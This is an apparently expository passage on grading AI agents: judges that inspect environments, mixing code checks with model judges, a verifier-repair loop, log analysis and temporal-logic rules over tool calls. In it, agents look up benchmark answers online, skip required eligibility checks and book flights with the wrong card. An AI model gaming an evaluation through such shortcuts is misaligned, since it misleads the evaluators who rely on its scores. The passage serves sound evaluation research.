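Gandalf's error rate was about two percentage points lower on both sets. The difference is too small to establish whether Gandalf makes fewer false passes or fewer false fails on individual items. AutoRubric probably did well because the trajectory includes the contents of each tool call, so it often shows what the agent wrote into a file. AutoRubric did much worse in Sanayei and colleagues' test, where it received only the agent's reply.

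AutoRubric costs far more than Gandalf on the banking tasks because it resends the whole trajectory to the model for every rubric item. Gandalf can inspect a file once and use it to judge many items.

Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf, the winning judge, but they also tested RewardKit, a similar judge that another team developed at about the same time. On the banking tasks, RewardKit's F1 was statistically indistinguishable from Gandalf's with three of four models, and RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less with all four. The general approach therefore seems to matter more than Gandalf's particular design.

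A judge that can write to the environment may alter the work it is grading. If it opens a spreadsheet, recalculates the formulas and saves the file, it could then find correct totals that the agent never saved. A judge that tests an email tool might send the message the agent failed to send.

Gandalf therefore starts only after the agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools cannot change the agent's work or the environment's data. AJ-Bench recreates each run separately, so a judge's changes would not affect other runs, but they could still spoil the evidence for the run being judged.

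### Splitting the rubric between programs and a judge

A rubric often mixes items that a program can check exactly with items that require judgement. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI start with a rubric written by people and convert every item that code can check accurately, such as a count or a file format, into a program. They run a mutation test on each new program before using it. A model judge scores the rest, after a human expert has verified that the judge receives the right material.

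The benefit can be roughly estimated from the agreement rates for single items in OpenComputer's human comparison. If errors are independent, a judge scoring all seven items of a task would get every item right about 57% of the time (0.922⁷). Using programs for five items and a judge for two would raise this to about 74% (0.973⁵ × 0.922²). This assumes that the two items left to the judge are no harder for it than the average item, which is probably optimistic.

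Shi and colleagues report that their programs agreed with their judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This is weak evidence that the conversion worked, because a program that passed everything would score 100% by this measure. It matters just as much how often the programs fail the items the judge failed, but the published figure excludes those items. Scale also sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

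Converting an item into a program can also change its meaning. For example, "The report clearly states the total overspend" might become a search for the right number, which an agent could pass by listing every number it found. Testing the program on a document with a wrong total would not reveal this problem. The team would also need to test it on a document that has the right total in a place where readers would miss it.

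Some items should still be scored by a model judge. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from OpenComputer because of their visual criteria, but they plan to release these tasks along with the judge they used to analyse them. Future benchmarks could then combine programs that read a diagram's file with a judge that assesses the finished drawing.

### Using disagreement to find faulty checks

A judge can also improve a state check without taking part in the final scoring. OpenComputer's repair loop, which fixed most of the faulty checks it found, works like this:

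1. The system generates about 15 fairly easy tasks for each application, and a strong agent attempts them.
2. It saves each trajectory and final state, so that every later comparison uses the same run.
3. A language model examines the run and gives a verdict on each criterion. The verifier separately checks the same final state.
4. The system compares the verdicts and sorts the disagreements by cause. It sets aside cases where the agent really failed.
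5. If the verifier seems to be at fault, the system changes its code or documentation. It may not change the run, the task or the expected result.
6. The new verifier checks the saved state again. The loop ends when it agrees with the language model on the disputed criteria, or after three rounds.
7. The system records what went wrong, so that later verifiers for that application can avoid the same mistake.

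Freezing the run makes it much easier to compare the verifier before and after each repair. If the agent repeated the task each time, the verdict could change because the final state was different rather than because the verifier had improved.

The loop counts a repair as successful when the verifier agrees with the judge, so if the judge is wrong and the system attributes the disagreement to the verifier, the repair makes a correct check worse. Sorting the disagreements by cause limits this risk. The system attributed the disagreement to the verifier in fewer than half of the tasks that had one, so it did not automatically accept the judge's verdict.

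The repairs seem to have helped overall, since they raised the verifiers' agreement with people by about nine points, but some checks may still have gotten worse. In Wan and colleagues' review of disagreements between the rules and the judge, a person sided with the rules about a third of the time. A loop that always followed the judge would have introduced an error in each of those cases.

Errors that the judge and the verifier share are harder to fix. The loop examines only disagreements, so it would miss a run that both graders wrongly passed. Easy tasks may make this worse, because a strong agent completes most of them and leaves few bad results to test the verifier on. The loop is therefore probably better at finding checks that reject good work than checks that accept bad work. Mutation testing would help find the checks that accept bad work.

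### Scoring by state, then reading the logs

Researchers can also keep a benchmark's official score and use a language model to look for problems in the agents' logs afterwards. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) collected 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used Docent, a tool based on language models, to search the logs for shortcuts, broken instructions, failed tool calls and obstacles in the environment. People checked a sample of the runs it flagged.

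The logs revealed problems that could have made scores too high or too low:

- In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper.
- A ready-made agent for τ-bench's airline tasks had real test tasks among its worked examples. The team found this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.
- On three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of the tasks they failed.
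- AssistantBench told agents not to guess, so some models withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

A score of zero also doesn't show how much damage a failure would cause. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark may correctly fail such a run, but it gives the same zero to an agent that books nothing, even though an airline would much prefer that the agent book nothing.

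Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that every serious evaluation should include an analysis of the agent's logs. Logs can help show whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability would carry over to practical use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous during the task. In a case study of τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the benchmark understate leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%.

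An error of that size is plausible, since the simulated customer made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed. If such errors were random, they alone would reduce a perfect agent's pass^5 from 100% to about 50% (0.87⁵).

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be needed with better benchmarks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. The two approaches also support each other. Once someone finds in the logs that agents are looking up answers on a website, the benchmark's builders can block that site or add a check for such lookups.

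The accuracy that log analysis needs depends on its purpose. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, so the search can be broad and people can discard the false alarms. Estimating how often agents take shortcuts is harder because it requires knowing how many cases the search missed. Kapoor and colleagues checked only flagged runs by hand, so their checks don't provide that number.

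Using a model to read the logs therefore has the same weaknesses as using a model judge, including errors from seeing only part of the run. These errors do less harm here because a mistake in the analysis doesn't automatically change the agent's score. But evaluators still have to decide how to score a run that passed the state check by taking a shortcut. If they leave the score unchanged, they reward the shortcut, but changing it makes the score depend on the judge's analysis.

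### Checking the order of steps with rules

A program can test some aspects of process without a judge. *AgentLTL*, published in July 2026, checks rules over the trajectory itself. Such rules can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For Mohammadi's support desk, a rule might be

¬refund W eligibility check,

where ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until". The agent must not issue a refund unless and until it has checked the customer's eligibility. A program can verify this from the list of tool calls, and it gives the same result every time. It would catch a skipped check even when the refund was correct, which is one kind of corrupt success.

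Rules of this kind work best when the events are tool calls. A rule could require the customer to agree before the agent files a return, but a program cannot easily determine whether "I suppose that's fine" counts as agreement. A model could classify that message, and a program could then check whether the agreement came before the return was filed.

In *AgentLTL*, a rule and a model judge agreed on 77.6% of trajectories, but with a kappa of only 0.09. Using the formula for kappa, the agreement expected by chance was

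*p*ₑ = (0.776 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.754,

or about 75%. The two methods therefore agreed only about two percentage points more often than chance would predict.

If the rule and the judge flagged the same number of trajectories, the published figures would mean that each flagged about 14 in every 100, but both flagged only about 3 of the same ones. Chance alone would produce about 2. Most of the 77.6% agreement comes from trajectories that neither method flagged.

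The two methods agree on more than three quarters of trajectories, but this doesn't show which was right on the rest. The judge may have missed violations of the rule, the rule may have flagged harmless steps, or the judge may have flagged problems the rule didn't cover. To find out, people would have to review the trajectories that only one method flagged. Until then, the agreement isn't enough reason for a developer to replace one method with the other.
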